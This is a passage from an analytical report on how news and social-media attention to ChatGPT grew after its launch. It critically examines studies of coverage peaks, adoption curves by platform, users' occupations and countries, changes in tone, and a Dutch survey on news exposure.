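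Coverage reached its highest peak on 7 and 8 February. Google introduced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the next day. Coverage then stayed at more than twice its late-January level.

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, found a similar pattern in 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets. They sorted the articles by topic and found that coverage of companies' technological development jumped in the weeks of 12 and 19 February. If those dates mark the start of each week, the increase came slightly after the two announcements and coincided with reports about the Bing chatbot's strange conversations, including one in which it told a *New York Times* columnist that it wanted to be alive. Coverage of regulation and security surged in the week of 7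 May, around the time of a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. It was much more capable than GPT-3.5, yet coverage did not exceed the February peak. Even after the congressional hearing on AI in May, The Decoder still described that peak as the highest. A rivalry between two of the world's best-known companies apparently drew more coverage than a considerable improvement in the technology. Contests had also drawn coverage to the human genome and to Go.

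Other measures show the same broad sequence. Sidorenko-Bautista, Cabezas-Clavijo and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Journalism*, followed ChatGPT's first year and found that visits to Wikipedia's articles about it rose around the launch and again in January. Mentions on Twitter jumped just after the launch.

The exact size of these peaks depends on what each database includes as news. About one in eight of the articles Xian and colleagues collected came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. In a database Sidorenko-Bautista and colleagues searched, one financial news service supplied 6,164 items, more than four times as many as the next outlet. A rise in such counts partly reflects companies beginning to mention ChatGPT in their own publicity.

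### How much of the growth belongs to the launch?

December gives the lowest reasonable estimate of the attention the launch drew. ChatGPT had no new model that month and no rival from Google or Microsoft, but news coverage had already reached a peak and there were nearly 250 million searches. Datos's estimate for January is about 590 million searches higher, so around 70 percent of January's searches were above December's level.

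Later events explain only part of that extra 70 percent. Attention to a subject can also keep growing because people tell each other about it, and a free chatbot spreads this way more easily than news of a distant accident. The steady climb in January looks at least partly like this kind of spread, since no single announcement came at its start.

The later announcements also depended on the launch to different degrees. The *New York Times* reported in December that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had issued a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to the company's search business, so Bard was largely a response. Microsoft already supported OpenAI and might have invested more anyway, but probably not with so much publicity. GPT-4 would have come out even without ChatGPT, but it might have been the first of OpenAI's language models to become famous, or it might have been available only to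 developers and drawn as little notice as GPT-3.

Researchers ordinarily count such consequences as part of a disaster's effect. When Birkland studied the two years after an oil spill, he did not subtract the hearings prompted by earlier hearings. By that standard, most of the growth up to early February, including the coverage of Bing and Bard, counts as an effect of the launch. But the six-month averages in Ryazanov and colleagues also span the release of GPT-4, the open letter and the congressional hearing, so treating the whole sixfold rise as an immediate reaction to the November launch would be misleading.

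Journalists' own interest in the subject may also explain part of the rise. Six months after the launch, chatbots were getting far more coverage than virtual reality or deepfakes, and about as much as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked more than a decade after its release. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, suggested to Columbia Journalism Review that the press paid so much attention because the tool directly affected journalism. If so, the coverage overstates how much everyone else cared. A Fox News poll in April found that about half of American voters were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

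### Counting people on the day they first post

The number of posts or articles cannot show whether a subject is reaching new people or the same enthusiasts are discussing it more. To try to separate the two, Alipour, Galeazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Social Dynamics*, collected nearly three million posts and news articles containing "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" between 25 November 2022 and 25 February 2023, from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and GDELT's news database. They measured first engagement by counting each user once per social platform, on the day of that user's first post. Someone who first posted on 3 December and then posted every day until February was counted only on 3 December.

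They added up these first posts day by day and divided by the total number of users at the end, which gives a line that climbs from 0 to 1. To compare platforms, they fitted a logistic function, or S-curve, to each line:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(t-b)}}$$

Here *t* is the number of days since the start of the window and *f*(*t*) is the share of all users who have joined by then. Researchers first used such curves to model populations, which grow almost exponentially while they are small and level off as they approach a limit.

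The curve reaches one half on the halfway day, *b*. The growth rate, *a*, sets how steep the curve is. The curve is steepest on the halfway day, when it rises by *a*/4 per day, so with *a* = 0.1 about 2.5 percent of all users join on that day. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/*a* days, or 44 days in this example.

A curve can be steep and still late, as when nearly everyone joins in the final fortnight. Alipour and colleagues therefore also calculated a speed index, which is the average height of the curve over a window of *T* days:

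$$SI = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{aT}\,\ln\frac{1 + e^{a(T-b)}}{1 + e^{-ab}}$$

The index lies between 0 and 1 and is high when most people join early. With *a* = 0.1 and a 90-day window, if half the users have joined by day 20, the logarithm is about 6.87, and dividing by 0.1 × 90 = 9 gives an index of 0.76. If it takes until day 40 for half to join, the logarithm is about 4.99 and the index is 0.55. Both curves are equally steep, so the difference comes from the 20-day delay.

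### Which platforms were fastest?

The table gives the fitted values for ChatGPT, and its last column gives the speed index for COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccine figures cover 1 November 2020 to 1 February 2021, a window of the same length as ChatGPT's.

| Source | Users counted | Growth rate *a* | Halfway day *b* | Speed index | Speed index for vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 15,403 | 0.051 | 52.1 | 0.445 | 0.482 |
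| Twitter | 982,111 | 0.052 | 53.5 | 0.432 | 0.501 |
| YouTube | 11,433 | 0.064 | 54.2 | 0.420 | 0.522 |
| Facebook | 72,011 | 0.071 | 64.4 | 0.318 | 0.589 |
| Instagram | 9,584 | 0.074 | 64.7 | 0.314 | 0.515 |
| News | 17,773 articles | 0.104 | 68.9 | 0.260 | 0.383 |

Reddit, Twitter and YouTube reached their halfway day in mid-January, about seven weeks after the launch. Facebook and Instagram reached theirs in late January, and the news in early February. Growth was steepest in the news, where the fitted curve rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 42 days, half the time it takes on Twitter. But the news curve starts so late that it has the lowest speed index.

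The index would be about 0.47 if the same number of newcomers had joined every day from the launch to the end of the window. Reddit and Twitter are fairly close to that. Facebook, Instagram and the news are well below it, which means that far more of their growth came in the second half. No platform gained most of its newcomers in an initial rush, although the discussion of the gene-edited babies, which had most of its posts in ten days, might suggest that pattern.

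The topics people discussed may explain part of the difference in speed. Education was the leading topic on Facebook, and it probably became more pressing when schools reopened in January. Reddit users wrote a lot about poems, songs and other creative uses, which they could try on the first evening. Twitter users focused relatively more on risks, and Instagram users on image generation. Alipour and colleagues did not test this explanation.

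The comparison between news and social media is not quite fair, because it counts each social media user once but counts every news article, even when many come from the same newspaper. As long as coverage keeps rising, these additional articles push the halfway day later. Counting each outlet only on the day of its first article would be a better match and would probably make the news look faster, since GDELT Project data show a sharp rise within a week. The search also found only articles with the keyword in the web address, so it missed those that mentioned ChatGPT in passing. The later growth in the journalism review's charts supports the general finding that news coverage was slow to reach full volume, but it doesn't show that journalists were slow to notice ChatGPT.

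### Did vaccine discussion really spread faster?

Discussion of COVID-19 vaccines has a higher speed index than discussion of ChatGPT on every platform. Alipour and colleagues attribute this to urgency, because vaccines concerned people's health during a pandemic. The gap is small on Reddit and very large on Facebook, which was the fastest platform for vaccines but one of the slowest for ChatGPT. A platform's speed therefore seems to depend on the topic.

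Part of the gap may come from the method, however. People had been arguing about COVID-19 vaccines for months before 1 November 2020, but someone who had posted about them all summer still counted as a newcomer on the day of their first post in November. Many of these people were counted early in the vaccine curve, which raised its index. ChatGPT had no such earlier posters because it did not exist before its launch. The researchers could have corrected for this by excluding everyone who had posted about vaccines in October.

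The ChatGPT window also begins five days before the launch, which slightly lowers its index. But the vaccine window begins eight days before Pfizer announced its trial results on 9 November 2020, so measuring from each event does not remove the gap. On Twitter, half the users had joined about 48 days after ChatGPT's launch and about 38 days after Pfizer's announcement.

The speed at which attention spread is also different from the total amount. On Twitter, nearly as many users posted about ChatGPT (982,111) as about vaccines (1,104,221), but news outlets published 31 times as many articles about vaccines as about ChatGPT. These totals are only roughly comparable because the two subjects required different search terms. On Facebook, the researchers also removed about three quarters of the ChatGPT posts as spam that used the hashtag to gain attention.

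### A plateau that the window creates

An S-curve levels off at an assumed limit on how many people will ever join. Here, that limit is the number who had joined by 25 February 2023. Interest had not levelled off by then, and GPT-4 had not yet been released, so the plateau is partly a result of when the researchers stopped counting.

Suppose, for example, that a subject follows an S-curve with *a* = 0.05, and that half of the people who will ever discuss it have started by day 90. A researcher who stops collecting data on day 90 sees only that half and treats it as the total. Half of *those* people had started by about day 68, so the halfway day appears to be 68 instead of 90. The value for the news is close to 68, but this does not prove that the same thing happened there.

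The fitted S-curves match the data only approximately. On the last day of the window, the Twitter curve reaches 88 percent and the news curve 92 percent, when the actual share of users or articles is by definition 100 percent. An S-curve also has only one steep stretch, but news about ChatGPT rose in early December, paused and rose again in January. The fits are typically off by 3 to 5 percentage points, so they can describe the general course but can't distinguish Reddit from Twitter.

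The speed index also depends on the length of the window. With the earlier example's values of *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 40, the index is 0.55 over 90 days but would be 0.78 over 180, because the curve is near its maximum for the added days. The comparison between platforms remains largely valid despite these problems, since all of them share the same window and a gap of ten days or more between Twitter and Facebook is unlikely to come from the curve alone. But CrowdTangle, which supplied the Facebook and Instagram data, covered only public content, so people who first discussed ChatGPT with friends in private posts do not appear.

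Data from a longer period would show whether growth continued at the same pace after February, but they would be hard to get for Twitter, which supplied about nine tenths of the posts. The company announced restrictions on researchers' access to its data in February 2023. Sidorenko-Bautista and colleagues had planned to follow the platform for a full year but had to stop in June.

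## Who spoke about ChatGPT first, and why did the tone change?

Statisticians, programmers and web developers were among the first people to post about ChatGPT on Twitter, while writers and editors tended to join later. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the discussion became more critical because sceptics arrived after the enthusiasts, not because people changed their minds. There is some evidence that later arrivals were less enthusiastic. But showing that early users kept their opinions would require tracking the same people over time, which none of the paper's models does.

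### How a language model sorted the users

The researchers collected 3,793,601 tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1,606,270 users between the launch and 1 February 2023. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each tweet's stance and infer each user's country and occupation.

To measure stance, the researchers asked the model whether each tweet showed a favourable view of ChatGPT and its impact, an unfavourable view or concerns, or no particular preference. Stance differs from sentiment, which is the emotional tone of a text. A student who writes "I'm furious that my school has blocked ChatGPT" expresses negative sentiment but a favourable stance. The researchers had first tried ordinary sentiment classifiers, which did poorly.

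To test the model's labels against human judgment, three people independently labelled 500 tweets. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is near the bottom of what researchers usually accept. One author then labelled another 500 tweets and agreed with the model on 87 percent. The model therefore matched one careful reader well on a task where such readers often disagree. It came from the company that makes ChatGPT, but it was about equally accurate on favourable and unfavourable tweets, so there is no sign of a strong bias. It labelled 51.0 percent of the tweets neutral and 30.6 percent favourable, leaving about 18 percent unfavourable.

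The model inferred countries for 715,890 users from the location field in their profiles. Its answers agreed with that field in 96.4 percent of a sample, but when the researchers examined whole profiles, they judged only 82.65 percent of the countries correct. The model also inferred occupations for 493,946 users from their descriptions of themselves. In a small check, two readers both considered about 85 percent of these occupations reasonable.

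Each occupation then received skill scores from O\*NET, a US government database that rates, from 0 to 7, how much of a skill a job requires. Among these users, the average programming score was 1.78 and the highest was 4.88. Writing scores varied much less, since most of the jobs need a fair amount of writing. Scores are assigned by occupation, so every editor has the same writing score.

Each country received scores from a system devised by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared survey answers from IBM employees around the world. The paper uses three of his dimensions, each scored from about 0 to 100:

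- individualism, how far people look after themselves and their close family instead of relying on a larger group;
- uncertainty avoidance, how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity;
- power distance, how far people accept that power is unequal.

The main models include only users with both a country and an occupation identified, so they cover 312,858 people, about one user in five. Twitter's users were also unrepresentative, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues regard as an advantage because they wanted to study people with a stake in ChatGPT, such as those in technology, the media and universities. That is reasonable for a study of who argues about a technology, but readers can infer very little from the results about nurses or builders.

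### The order in which people joined

To find out what predicted early posting, the researchers used a Cox model, a standard method for data on how long it takes until something happens. It works roughly like this:

1. Start the clock for everyone at 18:00 UTC on 30 November.
2. Each time somebody posts a first tweet about ChatGPT, compare that person's scores with the scores of everyone who has not yet posted.
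3. Choose the weights for the scores that make the actual order of first tweets as likely as possible.

In the simplest case, with one score *x* and one weight *β*, the chance that person *i* is the next to post is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{\beta x_j}}$$

where *R* is everyone still waiting, including *i*. The general pace of the discussion drops out of this comparison. A surge in January raises everybody's chances alike and does not affect who goes before whom. The researchers also let each occupation and each country have its own general tendency to join early or late, so that one large country could not pass for an effect of culture.

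The weight for programming skill is 0.095. Raising *e* to that power gives 1.10, so each additional level of programming skill goes with a rate of joining about 10 percent higher. The supplement lists the scores in their original units, so one level is one step on the O\*NET scale. The weight for writing skill is −0.027, which corresponds to a rate about 3 percent lower per level. The weight for individualism is 0.003 per point. Countries can differ by 50 points, which gives 50 × 0.003 = 0.15, or a rate about 16 percent higher. The paper rounds its weights to three decimals, so the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 19 percent. Mathematics, uncertainty avoidance and power distance had no clear relation to timing.

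"10 percent faster" means that if two people differ only by one level of programming skill, the more skilled one posts first about 52 times out of 100, not that they take 10 percent fewer days. If one person's job needs no programming and the other's needs the most, the second person posts first about 61 times out of 100. A difference of one level in writing skill has almost no effect on who posts first. With more than 300,000 people, a model can detect differences too small to notice in a conversation.

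Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among the early countries, and Pakistan, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Thailand and Nigeria were among the late ones. The early countries are also richer, and the model does not include income, so the apparent effect of individualism may be an effect of wealth.

A more basic limit is that the data include only people who tweeted about ChatGPT by 1 February. Studies of this kind usually also include people for whom the event has not happened yet, such as patients who are still alive when a drug trial ends. Without them, the model can describe the order in which people posted, but not whether programmers were more likely than writers to post at all. It also leaves out everyone who first tweeted about ChatGPT in February or later. If many writers did, the real gap between writers and programmers was wider than the model's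 estimate. The data also record when people first tweeted about ChatGPT, not when they first used it, although the paper sometimes calls the first tweet adoption.

### Who was favourable?

A separate model estimated how the same scores related to a tweet's stance. The table gives both models' results as percentages. "Odds" means the number of favourable (or unfavourable) tweets for each neutral one.

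| Difference between two users | Rate of joining | Odds of a favourable tweet | Odds of an unfavourable tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more level of programming skill | 10% higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| One more level of mathematics skill | No clear difference | 9% higher | 6% lower |
| One more level of writing skill | 3% lower | 10% lower | No clear difference |
| 50 more points of individualism | 16% higher | 14% lower | 35% higher |
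| 50 more points of uncertainty avoidance | No clear difference | 10% lower | No clear difference |
| 50 more points of power distance | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

According to the paper's abstract, people in technical roles joined the discussion earlier and were more positive, but this combines results for two different skills. Programming skill predicted early posting, while mathematics skill predicted a more positive stance but not early posting. Programming skill had no separate association with stance, though programmers may still have been more favourable than average because many of their jobs also require mathematics.

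The result for writers is also milder than the phrase "greater skepticism" suggests. Tweets from people whose jobs involve more writing were less likely to be favourable, but no more likely to be unfavourable. The difference is small, since 10 percent lower odds would reduce the favourable share from the overall average of about 31 percent to about 28 percent.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute these differences to economic interest, since ChatGPT helps people who analyse data and may replace people who write. An earlier study, *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, complicates this explanation. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) used about three million English tweets on ChatGPT, image generators and similar tools to compare 30 occupations. Because some professions are gloomier than others on any subject, they compared each occupation's tone with that of its members'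 ordinary tweets. Most occupations were more positive about generative AI than about other things. Illustrators were by far the most negative, and streamers, artists and writers were also negative. Lawyers, whose work is mostly text, were among the most positive.

Miyazaki and colleagues then compared tone with published estimates of how much each occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. More exposed occupations tended to be more positive, the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly feared replacement. The correlation was 0.71 on one of the two measures, but fell to 0.47 without the illustrators. Judging from the reported p-values, the calculation included only about 16 occupations, so a few unusual ones could easily change the result. Exposure also does not show whether AI would help workers or replace them. A data scientist might welcome AI for its help while an equally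 exposed copywriter fears being replaced. Rauchfleisch and colleagues reconcile the two studies in roughly this way.

The researchers had expected individualists to like ChatGPT more, partly because an American survey had found that more individualistic people viewed AI more favourably. They found the reverse when they compared countries. Both findings can be true, because the survey compared people within one country. Individualistic Americans can be keener on AI than other Americans even if the United States as a whole is less keen than, say, India. The researchers suggest that people in individualistic cultures saw a threat to their autonomy and creativity. That may be true, but country-level scores cannot show how individuals felt.

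### How newcomers can change an average

A composition effect is a change in the average opinion expressed that happens because different people are speaking, not because people change their minds. Suppose 1,000 people each tweet once about ChatGPT in December, and half of the tweets are favourable. In January, the same people each tweet once more, and 3,000 newcomers join them. The table shows two ways the favourable share could fall to 35 percent.

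| | Early users | Newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | None yet | 50% |
| January, if nobody changes their mind | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 1,400 of 4,000 (35%) |
| January, if the mood changes for everyone | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 1,050 of 3,000 (35%) | 1,400 of 4,000 (35%) |

The totals are identical, so no chart of overall opinion can tell these cases apart. One has to look at the early users separately.

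An average can even move in the opposite direction from every group in it. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) reports that the average Reddit comment became shorter over the years, even though each group of users who joined in the same year wrote longer comments over time, after an initial drop. Later groups started out with shorter comments and were much larger, so they pulled the average down. Someone running the site who saw only the average might have tried to fix a problem that did not exist.

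### Did the early users change their minds?

The paper's evidence for a composition effect comes from an additional model in the supplement. Each user's stance score is the average across all their tweets, with −1 for unfavourable, 0 for neutral and 1 for favourable. The score is about 0.001 lower for each day later that a user joined the discussion. Over two months, the difference is roughly 0.06, equivalent to three in every hundred users being entirely unfavourable instead of entirely favourable. Rauchfleisch and colleagues see this as support for their view that the discussion "turned sour" because the speakers changed.

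But the second case in the table above would produce the same result. The average for someone who joined on 1 December includes December's tweets, while the average for someone who joined on 30 January covers only three days. If the mood had worsened for everyone in January, late joiners would score lower because they posted only in the worse weeks. The average user posted between two and three tweets, so for many people the score reflects little more than the mood around the day they joined.

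Writers' late arrival cannot explain much of the decline either, although the paper's discussion section attributes most of the decline to it. Each additional level of writing skill lowers the stance score by only about 0.02, so the newcomers would have needed jobs with far higher writing scores than the early users to lower the average by 0.06. In the Cox model, however, writing skill hardly affected when people arrived. The 0.06 decline is also what remains after controlling for writing skill.

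Cultural differences should have made the discussion friendlier over time rather than more critical, because users in individualistic countries joined earlier and were less favourable. The paper's introduction describes the later users as coming from "more cautious cultural contexts", but its coefficients show that users in the early countries were more critical.

None of this shows that the early users changed their minds. They may well have been as enthusiastic in late January as in the first week. The researchers could probably find out from their existing data by comparing each person's December and January tweets, for everyone who posted in both months. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise a skill on an online platform, used this kind of test for a different question. It followed 1,712 people who were active both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found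 that their habits did not move towards those associated with AI. People who joined later did have different habits, so the change on that platform came from newcomers.

Miyazaki and colleagues come closest to such a test for opinions on Twitter. They sampled 3,000 users, 100 from each of 30 occupations, and collected their tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence from the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. People tweeted about AI more often afterwards, but the tone did not change overall. This fits the idea that opinions were stable, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns AI in general and the tool was not always ChatGPT. They also averaged all users' tweets for each day, so the people posting before and after were not necessarily the same. Three occupations did become more positive, including, surprisingly, illustrators, but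 with 30 occupations, one or two such results would appear by chance.

### Early and late users in Japan

Researchers can also compare early and late users during the same weeks, so that a general change of mood affects both groups. Fukuma, Noda and colleagues (2023) did this with Japanese tweets in *Investigating Quantitative-Qualitative Topical Preference*. The number of newcomers fell to its lowest point around New Year, so they counted everyone who had posted before 31 December as early and everyone else as late. They compared what the two groups posted from 31 December to 20 February.

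The early users talked more about where the technology was going, including the expected GPT-4, DeepMind's Sparrow, and connecting ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. The late users talked more about uses, such as spreadsheets, blogging, and whether ChatGPT could replace search engines. The late users also expressed a wider range of views within a topic. Fukuma and colleagues arranged the tweets on each topic along the line that best separated the two groups, and found that on average late users covered 82 percent of the combined range and early users covered 60 percent. The difference remained when they compared topics in which the two groups had posted similar shares of the tweets.

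So newcomers did bring different subjects, which is a composition effect in what people discussed. Rauchfleisch and colleagues cite a later version of this study as evidence that late adopters were more critical, but Fukuma and colleagues did not measure stance. Early users' typical topics included ChatGPT's inaccuracy, while late users' included cryptocurrency news and advertisements for essay-writing services. The topic summaries also need some caution because the researchers produced them with ChatGPT's help, and one of the sixteen is only a message that the Japanese text could not be summarised.

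In the Japanese data, about 89,000 users posted before 31 December, but only about 37,000 of them posted again by 20 February. If disappointed users were more likely to stop posting, those who remained would make early users look loyal even though many had lost interest. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes the same problem in feeds, where people seem to take longer over each item partly because the quick readers have already left. A test that followed only those who kept posting would therefore have to check who had dropped out.

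### The children's book

Some sceptics spoke out before January. In December, Ammaar Reshi, a product design manager in San Francisco, announced on Twitter that he had spent a weekend making a children's book with AI, using conversations with ChatGPT for the story and the image generator Midjourney for the pictures. Rauchfleisch and colleagues date the tweet to 10 December, while Windows Central's *Children's book created with AI sparks controversy and accusations of plagiarism* shows 9 December, probably because of time zones.

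The 12-page book, *Alice and Sparkle*, sold about 70 copies in its first days, according to TIME. The tweet appeared on screens more than six million times and received 1,300 replies, many from illustrators who wanted payment or credit when companies used their work to train AI. In the Twitter data, the tone turned sharply negative among writers, editors, art directors and other creative workers.

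The people speaking had changed, and these critics joined because somebody had given them a reason to be angry, not because they were slow to hear about ChatGPT. By 12 December only about a fifth of the users in the study had posted at all, so the critics were early compared with most users in the study. Birkland describes something similar after disasters, when an event brings in groups that already had a grievance and can now point to an example.

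It is less clear that they were angry at ChatGPT. Most of the complaints TIME quotes are about artwork, which ChatGPT had no part in. Several of the replies that Rauchfleisch and colleagues reprint do not mention ChatGPT, including one that calls AI the laziest way to make art. When a user quoted another tweet, the researchers gave the model the text of both, so a complaint about Midjourney could count as unfavourable towards ChatGPT because Reshi had named ChatGPT in the quoted tweet.

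A single dispute can also show up in much larger collections of tweets. *AI revolution or ethical dilemma?* (Hedrih, 2024) summarises Ng and Chow's analysis of 4.2 million English tweets from the first three months. They found excitement about coding and lesson plans, alongside worries about errors, bias and the treatment of the workers who label training data. Their list of common negative terms includes "stolen artwork" and "minimal effort", which both occur in one widely shared reply to Reshi.

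### Did the tone become more negative at all?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues plot the tone for individual occupations and countries but do not report how far it fell overall. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, found that the tone improved. The negative share of tweets fell from 21.75 percent in December 2022 to 13.94 percent in June 2023. The positive share rose slightly, from 35.79 to 37.97 percent, and most of the remaining change was an increase in neutral tweets.

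Koonchanok and colleagues measured sentiment, whereas the other study measured stance. Their period is also four months longer, so the tone could have worsened in January and recovered by June. All 314,645 of their tweets carried the hashtag #ChatGPT, and people often add a hashtag to reach an audience, perhaps to sell something. They removed obvious advertisements and the most active 1 percent of accounts, but a hashtag probably still attracts more promoters than critics. The best of the three classifiers they tried recognised, on average, only about two thirds of the tweets in each category, and they found that it underestimated negative ones. That affects the measured level of sentiment more than the trend, unless the kind of criticism also changed.

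Tone also depended on the topic. Of the subjects studied, only cybersecurity and jobs drew mainly negative tweets during the first twelve weeks, and this hardly changed later. Tweets about education, healthcare and art became more positive, while those about lawyers became more negative. People in computing and mathematical jobs, who appear as enthusiasts in the other studies, tweeted about cybersecurity more than any other subject.

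The improvement could also have come from a change in who was speaking. Miyazaki and colleagues found that tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence became more positive in early 2023, and traced nearly all of the change to tweets about cryptocurrency. After the launch, "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange, were among the words that most distinguished AI tweets from earlier ones. Promoters had started using a popular subject to advertise, and their tweets were usually positive. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that the public was warming to AI.

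Over a longer period, opinion on Reddit became more negative. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit's education forums, found a pattern like Koonchanok's in its first phase but interprets the falling negativity as part of an early shock, not a lasting trend. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent by late 2025, while the positive share hardly changed. Complaints also seem to have shifted towards the product itself, which users can dislike without being sceptical about AI. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that frustration with product updates grew from 2.4 to 7.8 percent of posts on ChatGPT's main forum, while ethical, legal and copyright concerns fell from 2.3 to 0.7 percent.

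### Fourteen languages

Most of these studies use mainly English tweets. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, compared 14 languages, using 6.9 million tweets about generative AI from June 2020 to May 2023. They needed a different sentiment classifier for almost every language, so Turkish and Dutch scores, for example, are not comparable. They therefore also scored 50,000 random tweets in each language and checked whether tweets about AI tools were more or less positive than those.

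Tweets about chatbots were more positive than ordinary tweets only in English and French. In the other 12 languages, including Japanese, Spanish, German and Korean, they were more negative. This does not fit the finding about individualism very well, since people in English-speaking countries and France tend to score high on it. But Germans and the Dutch do too, and many people tweet in English from countries that score low. The strangest result is for Italian, where tweets about chatbots stayed around −0.5 from the launch onwards while ordinary tweets scored close to zero. A gap that large, present from the start, could easily be a classifier error.

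Image generators were received much better, with tweets about them more positive than usual in 11 of the 14 languages. Murayama and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of tool had different audiences. Image generators came first but drew less than half as many tweets as ChatGPT, presumably from people who already liked new technology, while ChatGPT also reached people who worried about their jobs. The difference in tone would then be a composition effect between products rather than between months. The researchers also offer a simpler explanation, that people make pictures for fun and use chatbots for work. They did not compare how the same people tweeted about both kinds of tool, which would help to separate these explanations.

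In Murayama and colleagues' daily figures, sentiment dropped in several languages at once on 29 March 2023, for chatbots, image generators and other models alike. The gradual arrival of new posters can hardly explain such a sudden drop. Murayama and colleagues attribute it to Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but the Italian data protection authority didn't announce the ban until 31 March. The open letter calling for a pause in AI training was in the news on 29 March, so it is a likelier cause. Still, the news may have upset people who were already posting, or it may have prompted people who were already worried to start posting.

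## Did news coverage spread awareness of ChatGPT or shape opinion of it?

In the Netherlands, people who read more news about ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to learn that it existed, but researchers found no sign that the coverage changed people's opinions of it. This fits Bernard Cohen's distinction between news influencing what people think about and influencing what they think.

News coverage can make people aware of a technology or shape their opinion of it, and the two effects are easy to confuse. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), for example, cites evidence that public attitudes to a new technology can "mirror the news media's stance". Such a match, like the one McCombs and Shaw found in Chapel Hill, does not show whether the news influenced the public or the public influenced the news. Tracking both over time can help show the direction of influence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024)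 reports that Shehata and Strömbäck did this in Sweden and found that issues with more coverage in traditional news tended to become more important to the public.

### What a moral panic would look like

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for both effects in the Netherlands to learn whether the news was driving a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate about a supposed threat to society. In the usual definition, concern grows, people become hostile to whatever they blame, and they broadly agree about the threat and exaggerate it, all fairly suddenly. Sociologists first applied the term to subjects such as crime and migration, and later to technologies such as the social network Myspace.

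Most theories of moral panic give the news media a leading role, but few researchers had measured coverage and the audience's views together. Dubèl and colleagues divided the start of a panic into two steps. People first learn about a technology and come to see it as important, and then increasingly see it as harmful.

### A Dutch survey linked to the news

The researchers published their plan in advance and recruited 2,216 adults from an online panel for a survey. In the first wave, participants reported how many days a week they used each of the main Dutch newspapers and news sites. In the next four waves, all in 2023, the researchers asked them whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Participants who had heard of it rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much it would affect society and whether it would make society worse or better.

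| Wave | Dates in 2023 | People analysed | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect (7 = large) | Direction (7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | January/February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| 3 | March/April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| 4 | July/August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| 5 | September/October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Almost none of the increase in awareness came from people who had never heard of ChatGPT leaving the survey. Of the 1,083 people in wave 3, 57 percent had already known about ChatGPT in wave 2, compared with 56 percent of everyone in wave 2. The final figure of 88 percent may still be somewhat high for the whole country, because members of an online panel are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and people also learn that ChatGPT exists from being repeatedly asked about it.

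Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 news articles that mentioned ChatGPT between 1 January and 31 October 2023. The articles came from 17 outlets, with a newspaper's print and online editions counted separately. Software translated each sentence about ChatGPT into English and labelled it positive, neutral or negative, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human reader's. No established measure existed for how large an influence an article attributed to ChatGPT, so the researchers tried two rather crude substitutes, which were how far the sentences were from neutral and whether they contained more "strong" or "weak" words from a dictionary.

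They then estimated how much ChatGPT news each person had probably seen:

$$E_{r,t} = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{17} U_{i,r}\,A_{i,t}$$

Here *U* is the number of days a week that person *r* uses outlet *i*, and *A* is the number of articles about ChatGPT that the outlet published in the four weeks before wave *t*. If a newspaper ran 20 such articles, someone who read it five days a week and used no other outlet would score ln(100), or about 4.6. To measure exposure to a particular tone, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's term by the outlet's average tone.

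The table gives their nine hypotheses and the results.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Outlets pay more attention to ChatGPT over time | No. Attention rose, then fell, with a slight overall decline |
| More people hear of ChatGPT over time | Yes |
| People exposed to more coverage hear of it earlier | Yes |
| Outlets report a larger influence on society over time | No trend |
| People expect a larger influence over time | No. The model shows a slight decline |
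| Exposure to news that portrays a large influence raises people's own estimate | No clear effect |
| Coverage becomes more negative over time | No trend overall, though negative sentences became less common and neutral ones more common |
| People become more negative over time | No. The model shows a slight improvement |
| Exposure to negative news makes people more negative | No clear effect |

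### Who learned about ChatGPT from the news?

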